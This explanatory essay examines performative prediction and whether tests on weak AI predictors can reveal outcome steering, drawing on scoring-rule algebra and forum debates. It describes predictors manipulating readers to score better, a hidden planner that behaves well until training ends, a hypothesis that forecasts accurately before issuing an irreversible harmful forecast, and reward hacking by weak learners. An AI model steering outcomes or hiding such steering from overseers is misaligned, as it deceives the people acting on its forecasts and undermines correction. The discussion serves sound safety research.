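# Whether experiments on weak predictors reveal how stronger predictors would exploit their own influence

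## How a prediction can change what it predicts

Some predictions affect the events they describe. A forecast of rain doesn't change the weather, but people may act on a forecast about themselves and make it more or less accurate. Economists and sociologists have studied this effect for about a century. It matters to AI safety because one proposal for safe AI is to build a system that only makes predictions, and a system scored on accuracy may score higher by changing the events it predicts.

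The textbook case is a bank run. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a run in 1932 on an invented bank, the Last National Bank, which is flourishing until a false rumour of insolvency spreads among its depositors. Those who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms others, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Social scientists' use of the term *self-fulfilling prophecy* goes back to this essay, which defines it as a false account of a situation that prompts behaviour which makes the account come true. Merton thought this happened only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, for example, does not affect its orbit. In a footnote, he also describes the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the predicted event does not occur.

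People caught up in a self-fulfilling prophecy usually misread it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes that misreading part of the definition. In a bank run, the depositors take the collapse as proof that the bank was unsound all along. Banks do also fail because they are unsound, and the two kinds of failure look much alike from the outside. Biggs separates them by asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. If the bank would have survived, the belief caused the collapse. The cleanest test is to change the belief experimentally and observe the outcome.

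Software forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation service that predicts which road out of a concert will be fastest, and enough drivers then take that road to jam it. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Some school districts forecast which pupils will fail to graduate so that teachers can help them graduate, which would make the forecast wrong.

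This kind of influence can also look like forecasting skill. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people chose whether to take one box or two in five successive rounds, and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. When the AI predicted two boxes every time, its accuracy rose over the rounds because participants increasingly chose two boxes. Its accuracy stayed roughly level when it predicted one box every time. The AI's prediction never changed within either condition, so the gain in accuracy did not come from better forecasting.

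### Responses and fixed points

A *predictor* is a system that outputs forecasts, usually probabilities, and takes no other action. If it publishes a probability p for some event, the *response function* f gives the event's true probability, f(p), once people have seen the forecast. The function is flat for the comet, because the event's probability is the same whatever the forecast, but not for the bank.

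Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put a forecast in the place of Merton's rumour. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the figure in deciding whether to withdraw their money. The assumed response is

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper announces 10%, the formula gives a true probability of exactly 10%. If it announces 30%, the true probability is 24.6%, so the forecast is too pessimistic. If it announces 100%, the true probability is 94.6%.

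The *influence slope* is how many points the true probability moves when the published forecast moves by one point. Raising the forecast for this bank from 60% to 70% raises the true probability from 60% to 71.8%, an average slope of about 1.2. The slope is zero for the comet and negative for self-defeating forecasts, like the one about the road from the concert.

A *fixed point* is a forecast p for which f(p) = p, so it is correct once published. The 10% forecast is one of several fixed points of this response function. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023) that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast must change economic activity and thereby invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954 by showing that fixed points can exist. Their argument can be drawn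 on a square when the forecast is a single number between 0 and 1. The forecast runs along the bottom, the true probability runs up the side, and the two are equal on the diagonal. If the response function is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is a fixed point.

This settles whether a correct public forecast can exist when the response is continuous, but not which forecast a predictor will publish. That depends on how the developer scores the predictor.

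### Why accuracy can reward influence

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Some natural rules reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event's true probability is 70%, an honest forecast of 70% gets an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% gets only 0.30. Under a *proper scoring rule*, an honest forecast gets the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome.

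The best-known proper rule, the Brier score, squares the distance. Let q be the true probability. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not, and the penalty is p². The expected penalty is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part, (p − q)², is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero when the forecast equals the true probability. The second part, q(1 − q), is the penalty due to the event's own uncertainty. It is largest, at 0.25, when q is 0.5, and it falls to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to. When the forecast has no influence on the event, the predictor cannot change q, so the second part is fixed.

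Influence changes this, because q becomes f(p) and the choice of forecast now moves both parts at once. Here is what the newspaper's AI would pay, on average, for four of the forecasts it might publish about the bank:

| Published forecast | True probability of a run | Cost of misreporting | Cost of uncertainty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.003 | 0.185 | 0.188 |
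| 50% | 47.6% | 0.001 | 0.249 | 0.250 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

The 10% forecast is perfectly accurate, and the bank will probably survive it. The 100% forecast overstates the danger by more than five points and makes a run almost certain. Yet it has the lowest expected penalty of any forecast the AI could publish, because it greatly reduces uncertainty about the outcome with only a little misreporting.

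Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, constructs a starker example. The true probability is always one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to one half, and one point below it for higher forecasts. Forecasts of 0, one half and 1 therefore all miss by the same amount, but the expected squared error is 0.25 for the middle forecast and 0.01 for either extreme. The example is deliberately severe, since outcomes follow the forecast almost wherever it goes. Perdomo takes it as a reason for predictors to steer outcomes, because a forecast that merely matches its outcomes may explain none of their variation. Whether such steering counts as good prediction or as a hazard depends on which outcomes the predictor pushes the world towards, and the score doesn't measure this. Uncertainty adds the same amount to the expected squared error whether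 an event has a 5% or a 95% chance of happening.

Every proper rule has this problem, not only the squared one, because each splits into a part that honesty minimises and a part that depends only on the true probability. One example is the logarithmic score, which Oesterheld and colleagues identify with the loss that developers use to train large language models. Its second part is the entropy of the event, a standard measure of unpredictability.

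*Outcome steering* means choosing a forecast partly for its effect on what happens, so that the forecast scores better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast it with learning. A predictor can score well by fitting the world as it is or by changing the world to make it easier to predict, and we can't tell from accuracy alone how much each contributed.

### From bank runs to AI oracles

AI safety researchers encountered this problem when considering *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle cannot send money, run code or operate machinery, so it seems to have few ways to do harm. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even if engineers seal off every other channel, the answers still reach people, and a sufficiently knowledgeable oracle might use them to manipulate its readers. One remedy it proposes is a "counterfactual oracle", which earns a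 reward only on the rare occasions when an automatic process hides its answer from everyone, so it gains nothing by influencing readers.

Their paper assumed an oracle that was trying to escape control, but the worry about steering also applies to a predictor that only aims to be accurate. Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a hypothetical prediction machine, appeared in October 2019 and is now listed first in *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, an index of posts on the subject on the online forum LessWrong. Within two days, John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) raised the possibility that a machine's model of the world might include a famous predictor without the machine recognizing that predictor as itself. The machine would then have no reason to use its forecast to influence the outcome.

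In machine learning, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues observed in *Performative Prediction* (2020) that their field had neglected predictions that influence their own targets and had treated the results as unwelcome drift in the data. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes utterances that perform an action, such as "I apologise". A prediction is performative when publishing it changes the chances of the outcome it predicts.

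A prediction can influence its outcome without being flawed. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that people consult an oracle because they want its answers to influence them, and that the danger is the system's freedom to select among answers. A flood warning that leads a town to reinforce its defences, for example, has changed the outcome and served its purpose. The concern is a predictor that chooses its warning to improve its own score.

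Rubi and Johannes, two researchers writing on the Alignment Forum, named the two sides of this distinction. A *consequence-blind* predictor ignores the effects of its own forecast when choosing it, and a *consequence-aware* predictor takes them into account. Under the Brier penalty, the consequence-blind predictor treats q as given and chooses the p that matches it, while the consequence-aware predictor treats q as f(p) and chooses the p that minimizes the whole sum. Rubi and Johannes also considered the extreme case of consequence-aware prediction, suggesting that since human life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which nobody is left alive or in control.

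A consequence-blind predictor can still affect outcomes. Suppose one announces a 30% risk for each of a large number of banks like the newspaper's, and runs occur at 24.6% of them. Its developers retrain it on that record, it announces 24.6%, and runs occur at about 19.5%. Enough rounds of this bring the forecast down to the fixed point at 10%, although the predictor isn't steering toward any particular outcome. A consequence-aware predictor with the same scoring rule and full knowledge of f would steer, announcing 100% on the first day. Both predictors end up with good scores, and both change how many banks face a run.

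### What steering requires

A predictor needs three things to steer outcomes. It needs an *incentive*, meaning that its training or scoring gives it a reason to prefer forecasts with convenient effects. A newspaper's AI trained only on bank failures of the past century may lack this, since no forecast it makes can alter that record. It also needs the *ability* to work out what those effects will be, which the newspaper's AI would lack if it could not anticipate how depositors behave. Finally, it needs an *opportunity*, meaning that someone reads the forecast and can act on it.

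A predictor can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others, which complicates any test for steering. If a predictor does not steer in a test (a *null result*), it could lack the incentive, which would be reassuring about more capable successors built in the same way. It could equally have the incentive but lack the skill, or the test could have given it nothing to influence.

The stakes also vary independently. A *weak* predictor could not do much harm through its forecasts even if it tried, and a *strong* predictor could. A predictor may be weak because it has limited skill, or only because its readers are few and sceptical, so a weak predictor might still steer competently in a game whose outcome matters to nobody. Researchers can run such games cheaply and repeat them freely, whereas a failed test on a strong predictor might cause a real bank to fail.

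Views differ on whether experiments on weak predictors can reveal how strong ones would exploit their influence. On the *late view*, a predictor's tendency to steer outcomes through its forecasts appears only once it is so capable that testing it is dangerous. On the *early view*, low-stakes tests on weak predictors expose this tendency while there is still time to correct it. On the *design view*, safety must come from the training procedure. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such procedure, *consequence-invariant training*, in which no training signal depends on what the predictor's published forecasts cause.

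## The case that steering appears only when a failed test is dangerous

People who hold the late view accept that accuracy can reward a predictor for changing outcomes. They doubt that a weak predictor will act on that reward. They have made their case mostly in pieces, in online discussions of oracles, and the pieces fit together as an argument in four steps:

1. To steer, a predictor must model its readers, know that its own output reaches them, and search over possible outputs for one with convenient effects.
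2. A weak predictor lacks at least one of these abilities, so a test on it gives a null result.
3. A predictor with all three abilities can already move people and events.
4. The first informative failure is therefore a harmful one.

If the steps hold, a developer could test one generation of predictors after another, find no steering each time, and still have no evidence about the generation whose steering would be dangerous.

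### The abilities that steering requires

John Maxwell illustrates the first step with a human forecaster. A prominent stock analyst thinks that Acme Corp is overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing a column saying so, the analyst realises that it would make investors sell, after which the stock would probably no longer be overvalued. So the analyst drops the column and looks for a fixed point, meaning a column that will still be true after investors have read it. Ordinary forecasting only involves forming the opinion about the stock. Checking what publication would do and searching for a replacement are extra work, and Maxwell argues that a predictor won't do it unless it has extra machinery for the purpose.

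The search matters because the best-scoring forecast can be far from the honest one. Suppose the newspaper's AI from the bank example starts at the 10% fixed point and makes only small changes that lower its expected penalty. It will stop at about 3%, where the penalty is 0.078 instead of 0.090. The 100% forecast scores better still, but most of the forecasts in between score worse than the starting point. To find the 100% forecast, the AI has to consider the whole range and predict how depositors would react to figures it has never published. That fits the late view. But announcing 3% when the true probability is about 8% is already small-scale steering, and the AI could get there by trial and error.

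It may be hard for a predictor to account for its own output reaching readers, because the effect of a forecast depends on its content, which the predictor hasn't yet determined. If the predictor tries to simulate itself, the simulated predictor has to simulate itself too, and so on without end. Maxwell supposes that a practical system would stop this regress by using a coarse model of itself.

A coarse model may be enough, though. A commenter called Bunthut imagined a predictor whose only belief about itself is that the metal box on your desk always announces whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The predictor need not recognise that it is the box. Suppose you ask how likely your digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how carefully you protect them, which depends on the box's forecast, and a low figure will push you towards using paper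 and paperclips. The predictor therefore concludes that the box will announce the lowest self-fulfilling figure, and it gives that figure because announcing it will make it correct. The example assumes that the box already has a habit of steering, so it explains how the habit could persist but not how it would begin. Still, the first step probably assumes that steering requires more self-knowledge than it does.

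Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thought that training might give a predictor this self-knowledge anyway. If the training data contain so much about the predictor that it has to model itself, it will hold the same information both in the machinery that makes its predictions and in its picture of the world. Training tends to favour simpler models, and a model that used the same machinery for both would be simpler. Maxwell answered that people have brains without thereby knowing how brains work, and the two did not reach agreement. If Hubinger is right, self-recognition depends partly on what is in the training data, and a fairly weak predictor could acquire it early.

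The remaining ability is modelling the readers. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat large language models as predictors of the text that people put online. What people write depends heavily on their circumstances, so a highly capable model has to understand both the author and the world around them. They expect the model to simulate an author's immediate surroundings closely and remote events only roughly, because each further bit of world-modelling improves accuracy less. On this account, a model could predict text well for a long time while having only a vague idea of how readers would respond to its forecasts.

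### Why tests on weak predictors would find nothing

Whether a predictor could gradually learn to steer depends on how its developers train it. In a comment on Maxwell's post, Lukas Finnveden distinguished online from offline training. In online training, the predictor makes forecasts about the real world, waits for the outcomes, and learns from its errors. Any version that happens to make its forecasts come true will score well, so Finnveden expected enough of this training to produce a predictor that looks for fixed points. In offline training, the developers train the model on a finished record of questions and outcomes, then freeze it. Its forecasts can't change the record, and Finnveden agreed that steering would probably not develop.

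The view that steering appears late is most plausible for predictors trained offline. A predictor trained online might steer clumsily at first, and testers could catch it then. One trained offline gets no practice at steering, so if it ever steers, it has to work out how from general knowledge.

In a LessWrong exchange about this possibility, one participant asked whether careful *credit assignment* (choosing which results count for or against the model) would avoid the problem. Training a model on whether its forecasts came true rewards self-fulfilling forecasts if developers read and act on them first, but not if nobody looks at them until the outcome is settled. Another participant replied that a superintelligent model could deduce from first principles that self-fulfilling forecasts exist, even if it had never encountered one in training.

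The reply included a scenario in which someone asks an oracle to complete a piece of text. The oracle considers the possibility that a hostile AI has already taken over, studied the oracle's weights, and filled the solar system with copies of a completion that would turn the oracle hostile if the oracle read it. Because those copies would far outnumber all other completions, the oracle predicts one of them, reads its own output, and becomes the hostile AI it had imagined. The next response called this far-fetched. It is, because the oracle would have to take a very odd hypothesis seriously before anything had happened to support it.

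The reply can be made without the scenario, however, because it depends only on the claim that a capable model can reason about things it has never practised, which is hard to dispute. But it doesn't explain why a model would steer. A model might be able to reason about self-fulfilling forecasts, as any economist can, and still report its best estimate.

### From prediction to planning

In *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, Langosco tries to explain why a predictor would steer. A consequentialist here is a system that pursues its objective like an expected-utility maximiser and considers every route to it, including manipulating people or hacking its own computer. Langosco looks for the flaw in each of several proposals for a harmless predictor. One is to train the model offline and never act on its outputs during training, so that it has no opportunity to learn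 manipulation.

Langosco objects to that proposal because of how a general predictor is trained. Long before it could manipulate anyone, it makes thousands of small decisions every second, such as which inputs to attend to and whether to keep thinking or answer. Training has shaped all of these decisions to serve accuracy, so when the model later gains a new ability, it would naturally generalise by using that ability for accuracy too. Langosco grants that this isn't logically necessary, and offers it as a default assumption in the absence of better knowledge.

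Langosco wrote in the comments that, during training, the planner inside the model would at first behave like a harmless predictor because it didn't know how to do better, then keep doing so on purpose once it understood its situation. Someone watching the model would see no difference until the planner acted, when it would be too late to correct it. This is the closest any of these discussions comes to stating step 4 outright.

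A commenter objected that the same story would fit almost any bad behaviour. For example, a model could detect whether it is in training, predict normally if so, and otherwise display a picture of a paperclip. That model would also pass every check during training, yet nobody expects training to produce it. Someone who predicts hidden steering has to explain why training would produce steering in particular. Langosco tries to explain this with an informal argument about generalisation, but says it is much less certain than a theorem would be.

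The same commenter also doubted that a planner could survive training. *Gradient descent*, the standard training method, changes a model in small steps, each of which reduces its error. Training would have to produce imperfect planners before it could produce a perfect one. An imperfect planner would sometimes wrongly conclude that training was over and give up some accuracy to influence the world. This would increase its error, and the next steps would weaken whatever had caused the increase. Those steps might instead teach the model to hide its planning better, but the commenter thought it much simpler for the model to stop planning.

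The two sides disagree about timing, and neither offered an experiment. The commenter assumes there is a period when the planner is good enough to try steering but not good enough to conceal it. Langosco assumes the planner goes more or less directly from not knowing how to steer to knowing when to refrain. If the commenter's period exists, either training removes the tendency or testers have a chance to see it, and in both cases the view that steering appears only late is wrong.

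The commenter put part of the objection mathematically. Write L_μ(m) for the average penalty that model m would get in the world that model μ's forecasts have produced. A predictor that steered would try to minimise L_μ(μ), its own penalty in its own world. Gradient descent doesn't do this, because it compares models on data it takes as given and gives no credit for having made the data easier. According to the commenter, what it selects for is closer to

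L*(μ) = L_μ(μ) − min_m L_μ(m),

the model's penalty minus the lowest penalty that any model could have got in the same world. A predictor that makes the world easier to predict lowers both terms and gains little.

For the newspaper's AI, L* is just the part of the penalty that comes from misreporting, because no forecaster can avoid the part that comes from uncertainty. L* is 0 for the 10% forecast and 0.003 for the 100% forecast. The 10% forecast therefore does better on L*, although the 100% forecast did better on the full penalty.

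Langosco did not think this made L* safe. A predictor that took control of its inputs and filled them with random noise would also bring L* close to zero, since no other model could predict the noise better. In the bank example, L* is zero at 10%, 60% and 90% because all three are fixed points, so it is the same for a calm town as for one where a run is likely. The commenter replied that gradient descent would not converge on the noise strategy. If the inputs were almost random, the model could improve its score immediately by learning the remaining pattern, and gradient descent would lead it to do that rather than destroy the pattern for a more distant benefit.

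This argument concerns what training rewards. Langosco had assumed a fixed training record, where the model has even less to gain from influence, and still thought the model dangerous because a sufficiently intelligent one could work out how to affect its data at the first attempt. The algebra doesn't address that worry, but it does show that the worry depends on Langosco's claim about generalisation, since a predictor trained on a fixed record would have to pursue a goal in deployment that training never favoured.

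### A hypothesis that forecasts well until it matters

In a comment on Maxwell's post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy described another way a predictor could behave well before issuing a harmful forecast. The comment treats the predictor as a Bayesian reasoner, which considers many hypotheses at once and gives more weight to those that have forecast well. Some hypotheses might amount to intelligent agents with their own aims. Such an agent could forecast correctly to gain weight and then, at a time it chose, issue a forecast designed to have irreversible effects.

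Ordinary testing would not expose the agent if its forecasts match those of an honest hypothesis. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. When the forecasts match, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. An agent that starts with a thousandth of the honest hypothesis's weight still has a thousandth after ten thousand matching forecasts, while hypotheses that forecast badly have lost nearly all their weight.

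If the decisive forecast doesn't come true, the predictor will reduce the agent's weight, possibly too late to matter. A self-fulfilling forecast will instead increase the agent's weight.

Kosoy thought that a sufficiently powerful predictor would probably encounter hypotheses like this. Following an argument by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, Kosoy gave the example of a hypothesis that our universe is a simulation run by some other agent, who could try to influence the predictor by choosing what the simulation contains. This is speculative. Kosoy also acknowledged that realistic learning algorithms only approximate Bayesian reasoning, and it isn't clear what in a neural network would correspond to a hypothesis that starts steering only later.

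Even if Kosoy is right, the danger differs from outcome steering. A predictor that steers to improve its score has a reason to do so even in a trivial game. Kosoy's agent has a different goal and predicts accurately only as a means to it, so it has a strong reason to behave well in the game and wait. Kosoy's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust null results in general, but a much weaker reason to think that steering for the sake of the score would stay hidden.

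### Planning, skill and reach

Step 2 assumes that steering takes deliberate planning. Abram Demski questioned this in the same thread, pointing out that a predictor and a reader who tends to do as it predicts can settle into a self-fulfilling pattern even though neither is looking for one. Someone who holds the late view can answer that drifting to a fixed point isn't steering. The consequence-blind predictor that ended up at 10% for the bank was only correcting its errors. To refute step 2, an experiment would have to find a simple learner that can't plan but still moves towards forecasts that score better because of their effects, as in the small move from 10% to 3%.

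Step 3 assumes that a predictor gains skill and influence together, and the reason for building powerful oracles gives this some support. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* presents oracles as attractive because they might be easier to align than other systems and still be powerful enough to bring about a "pivotal act", an action large enough to change humanity's prospects decisively. People who consult an oracle for that purpose intend to act on its answers, so it will have influential readers by the time it is good enough to be worth consulting.

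But a predictor with all three abilities is still weak if its readers have little influence. Developers could give such a predictor a toy market with a few paid participants and score it on the result. Step 3 fails if they can run this test before the predictor has influential readers. Whether they can depends on the order in which the predictor gains its abilities.

A predictor this skilled might recognise the toy market as a test, but it would hold back only if doing so served some later goal, because holding back would lower its test score. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a pure predictor is *myopic*, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and never sacrifices one forecast to make later ones easier. As Demski noted, a myopic predictor might still steer by making self-fulfilling forecasts to do well on the question in front of it. But it would have no reason to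 hide this ability, so if it could gain by moving the toy market, and had learned how, it should move it.

The late view therefore holds only if predictors look beyond the current question or nobody sets up the toy market in time. Myopia is an assumption about how training turns out, and no developer can take it for granted. Hubinger and colleagues themselves warn that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, it could do anything in situations unlike its training.

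## The case that small, low-stakes experiments reveal the problem early

If developers can't take the results of training for granted, the natural response is to run experiments. An early version of this view appeared in the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 post by Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The post explained why GiveWell did not recommend a charity that hoped to work out a theory of safe AI before anyone built a powerful AI. Karnofsky objected that this meant risking the world on a complicated, untested theory, and that complicated plans usually fail without feedback. Karnofsky favoured "tool AI", software like Google Maps that scores the possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car, and thought a powerful tool would let people test the goals of a more autonomous system before switching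 it on.

A tool of this kind still makes forecasts that people act on, and commenters soon raised the danger of self-fulfilling answers. One suggested that separate copies of a predictor might even nudge events to make each other's forecasts come true, without communicating. Another asked whether a developer could prevent this by design. The first commenter thought so, in practice, and expected that people who could experiment safely would fairly easily find a set-up whose predictions were not significantly self-fulfilling. But the commenter added that this strategy is no help "when a failed experiment destroys the world".

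The disagreement is therefore mostly about the "if". The commenter accepted that experiments would find a well-behaved set-up and doubted only that anyone could run them safely. The commenter also set a low standard for good behaviour, leaving aside whether the forecasts would be useful, so a predictor that gave 50% for everything would meet it.

Others in the thread were less worried. A participant with some expertise in the field guessed that developers would get self-fulfilling prophecies only if they designed for them, and that such flaws would not be hard to notice. Another thought people would very probably discover that an oracle was unreliable long before it was good at manipulation. The commenter who had written the "if" replied to the first participant that a predictor's own behaviour is an ordinary fact about the world, so a general-purpose predictor might account for it by default.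 The two agreed that they could not say much more without looking at specific algorithms.

The early view is that steering comes from a training signal that depends on the forecast's effects, and that developers can build such a signal at any scale. The predictor doesn't need to be persuasive, because experimenters can use simulated or paid readers who follow its forecasts. Experimenters can also keep the stakes low by limiting who reads the forecasts and what those readers can do with them. Developers can then repeat small tests until they know which training set-ups produce well-behaved predictors, and use those set-ups for strong predictors.

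### A signal that works at any scale

The claim about the training signal has a simple mathematical basis. The expected Brier penalty for publishing p is (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)). When the predictor raises p slightly, the penalty changes at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is the influence slope at p. The first term corrects misreporting, and a consequence-blind predictor responds only to that. The second term comes from influence. At the newspaper bank's 10% fixed point the first term is zero, but the slope there is 0.4, which makes the second term 0.32. A predictor whose training includes both terms will therefore lower its forecast, even though the forecast is already correct.

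The second term doesn't depend on how capable the predictor is. Even a program with one adjustable number would respond to it, as long as the program published slightly higher and slightly lower forecasts and kept whichever scored better. The program would move its forecast slightly from 10% towards 3% without a model of depositors or of itself as a predictor, and an experimenter would see that happen.

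### Supplying the influence

A real predictor has to earn its influence, whereas an experimenter can set the influence slope by hand. Consider a game in which the predictor announces the probability that a light will come on. In some rounds a simulated reader sees the forecast and switches the light on with exactly that probability. In the remaining rounds a random process switches it on 30% of the time. If the reader takes part in a share w of the rounds, and the predictor can't tell which rounds those are, the response function is

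f(p) = wp + 0.3(1 − w),

and w is the influence slope. A forecast of 30% is correct at every setting in the table below, with an expected penalty of 0.210, but once the reader takes part it no longer scores best.

| Share of rounds with the reader | Best-scoring forecast | True probability after it | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 0.210 |
| 20% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 0.207 |
| 30% | 15% | 25.5% | 0.201 |
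| 40% | 0% | 18% | 0.180 |

A consequence-blind predictor would settle at 30% in every row. If the forecasts fall as the experimenter raises w, the predictor is steering.

The game also shows why it helps to control how much influence the predictor has. With the reader in 20% of rounds, steering improves the score by less than 0.003. A learner that compared 23.3% with 30% by average score alone would need roughly 50,000 rounds of each before the difference reached twice its standard error. With the reader in 40% of rounds, it could tell 0% from 30% after about 800 rounds of each. Simulated readers can play 50,000 rounds cheaply, but paid readers can't. A test with people therefore needs strong influence, or it will give a null result because the predictor has had too little practice.

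Like the toy market, this game keeps the stakes low even for a capable predictor, as long as the predictor outputs only a number and nobody uses the number for anything else. In the 2012 thread, the commenter who had warned about failed experiments accepted that an oracle giving a single number was unlikely to be a big problem, though a long series might be. The game tests whether a training set-up rewards steering, and whether this learner can find that reward when it is easy to find. It leaves out the skill of anticipating real readers, who don't follow a one-line formula.

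### Steering without a reward for it

A signal that passes through a forecast's effects can produce steering. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* (2019) that steering might also arise without such a signal. Self-supervised learning hides parts of a file and trains a system to fill them in, which is how language models learn to predict the next word. Byrnes asked what would happen if the system's answers began to affect what it read next.

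In Byrnes's example, researchers ask a system to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", then feed it journal articles about whatever material it names. Suppose articles on pyrite tend to be confusing and articles on hematite tend to be clear. When the system evaluates "pyrite" as an answer, it may also predict the confusing articles that would follow, rate the whole sequence as incoherent, and answer "hematite" instead. It would then have chosen its answer partly for how it would affect what the system read later, although its training rewarded only the correct next word.

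A commenter called interstice objected that this would be a mistake in probability. Suppose the system gives pyrite a 60% chance and hematite 40%, and expects one of a thousand equally likely articles after "pyrite" but one of only ten after "hematite". Each complete pyrite sequence has a probability of 0.06%, and each hematite sequence has 4%. A developer who asks for the single most likely sequence will always get hematite, but sampling from the system's probabilities will give pyrite the correct 60% of the time, because the thousand small probabilities add up to 60%. The apparent steering depends on how the developer extracts the answer, which the developer can change without retraining the model.

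Interstice also argued, like Langosco's critic, that gradient descent would not teach the system to steer. Byrnes had imagined a system that outputs "Help I'm trapped in a GPU!" so that someone will respond by feeding it easy data. Interstice pointed out that this output is a bad prediction of the next word, so training would weaken whatever produced it. Interstice granted that manipulative predictions were possible in principle but said they did not seem to occur in the systems of the time.

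Byrnes accepted much of this but argued that the problem could arise from how the system reasons. To predict the next word well, a system has to guess the wider context, just as a television viewer who recognises the start of a commercial break can predict the next few minutes. Suppose it assigns a high probability to "pyrite" and a low one to a confusing article, then gets evidence that "pyrite" leads to such an article. It should raise its estimate for the confusing article. If it lowers its estimate for "pyrite" instead, it has let an answer's consequence influence the answer. People often make this mistake, and Byrnes saw no way to guarantee that an AI never would.

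In the post, Byrnes gave readers a "homework problem" and did not know the answer. The task was to prove experimentally whether, and under exactly what conditions, this happens in language models built on the Transformer, the neural network design that most of them use.

Researchers can try two tests on small models. The solar-cell example suggests the first, in which researchers feed the model articles about whichever material it names in one condition and fix the articles in advance in the other. If the model has had the chance to learn about each arrangement and answers "hematite" more often in the first condition, the difference is evidence of steering. Byrnes also proposed a check inside the model. Developers could put a marker that begins a new file between each answer and the articles that follow it, then examine whether the model treats the text on either side as independent. If it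 does, it hasn't connected its answers with its later reading.

These tests cover only part of the danger Byrnes had in mind. Byrnes thought developers could probably stop a system from learning about the loop through experience, for example by fixing the training data in advance. The harder case was a system that had never experienced the loop but knew it was an AI, knew how people use AIs, and inferred that its outputs would reach someone. A small model that can't make this inference will pass the tests, but its result won't show what a larger model would do. The "trapped" message is also a reason for experimenters to consider more than their chosen readers, because researchers who watch a training run or inspect its logs can also change what the system receives.

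### Evidence from weak systems in general

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a broader argument for experiments in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that most technologies improve in stages, in response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that engineers must get superintelligent AI right on the first try. They expect a long middle period in which AIs, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. People could observe and correct problems during that period.

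The essay's main complaint applies to some versions of the late view, though the essay isn't about predictors. Barnett and colleagues regard a theory as unfalsifiable in practice if it predicts trouble only from future superintelligent systems and nothing testable about earlier ones. Someone who expects a null result from every weak predictor and disaster from the first strong one holds such a theory. The late view avoids this complaint when it links steering to planning, because experiments on simple learners can test that link.

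Their evidence that gradual correction works is less convincing for steering. They point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong, and fixed it in later versions. This works for faults that users notice. But if a newspaper's AI says a bank run is certain and the run happens, readers see a successful forecast and have nothing to report. Developers who relied on ordinary use could therefore release many versions without discovering any steering. Finding it early requires controlled tests, in which the experimenter varies how much influence the forecasts have and compares the results.

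Two examples in the comments under the essay more directly support the view that small experiments reveal the problem early. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. In a 2004 project, researchers rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a track, expecting it to follow the circuit, and it learned to drive forwards and backwards along one straight stretch. Both systems were very weak, and both found ways to exploit a badly designed reward by trial and error, without understanding what their designers wanted. The commenter cited these examples for a different reason, to show that this kind of failure was known before Yudkowsky wrote about it. Neither example involves forecasts, but both show that a faulty incentive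 can produce visible misbehaviour in a weak system when the reward depends on what the system's actions cause.

Another commenter replied that demanding empirical evidence misses the point of many arguments about AI risk, because there are good reasons to expect some dangerous behaviours not to appear, or to be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable. In the commenter's view, if a person can think of a strategy for deceiving a model's trainers that current models can't carry out, that is reason enough to worry about future models that could. The commenter also complained that when researchers produce such behaviour in a small system, critics dismiss it as artificial, although the experiment was only meant to show that the behaviour is plausible.

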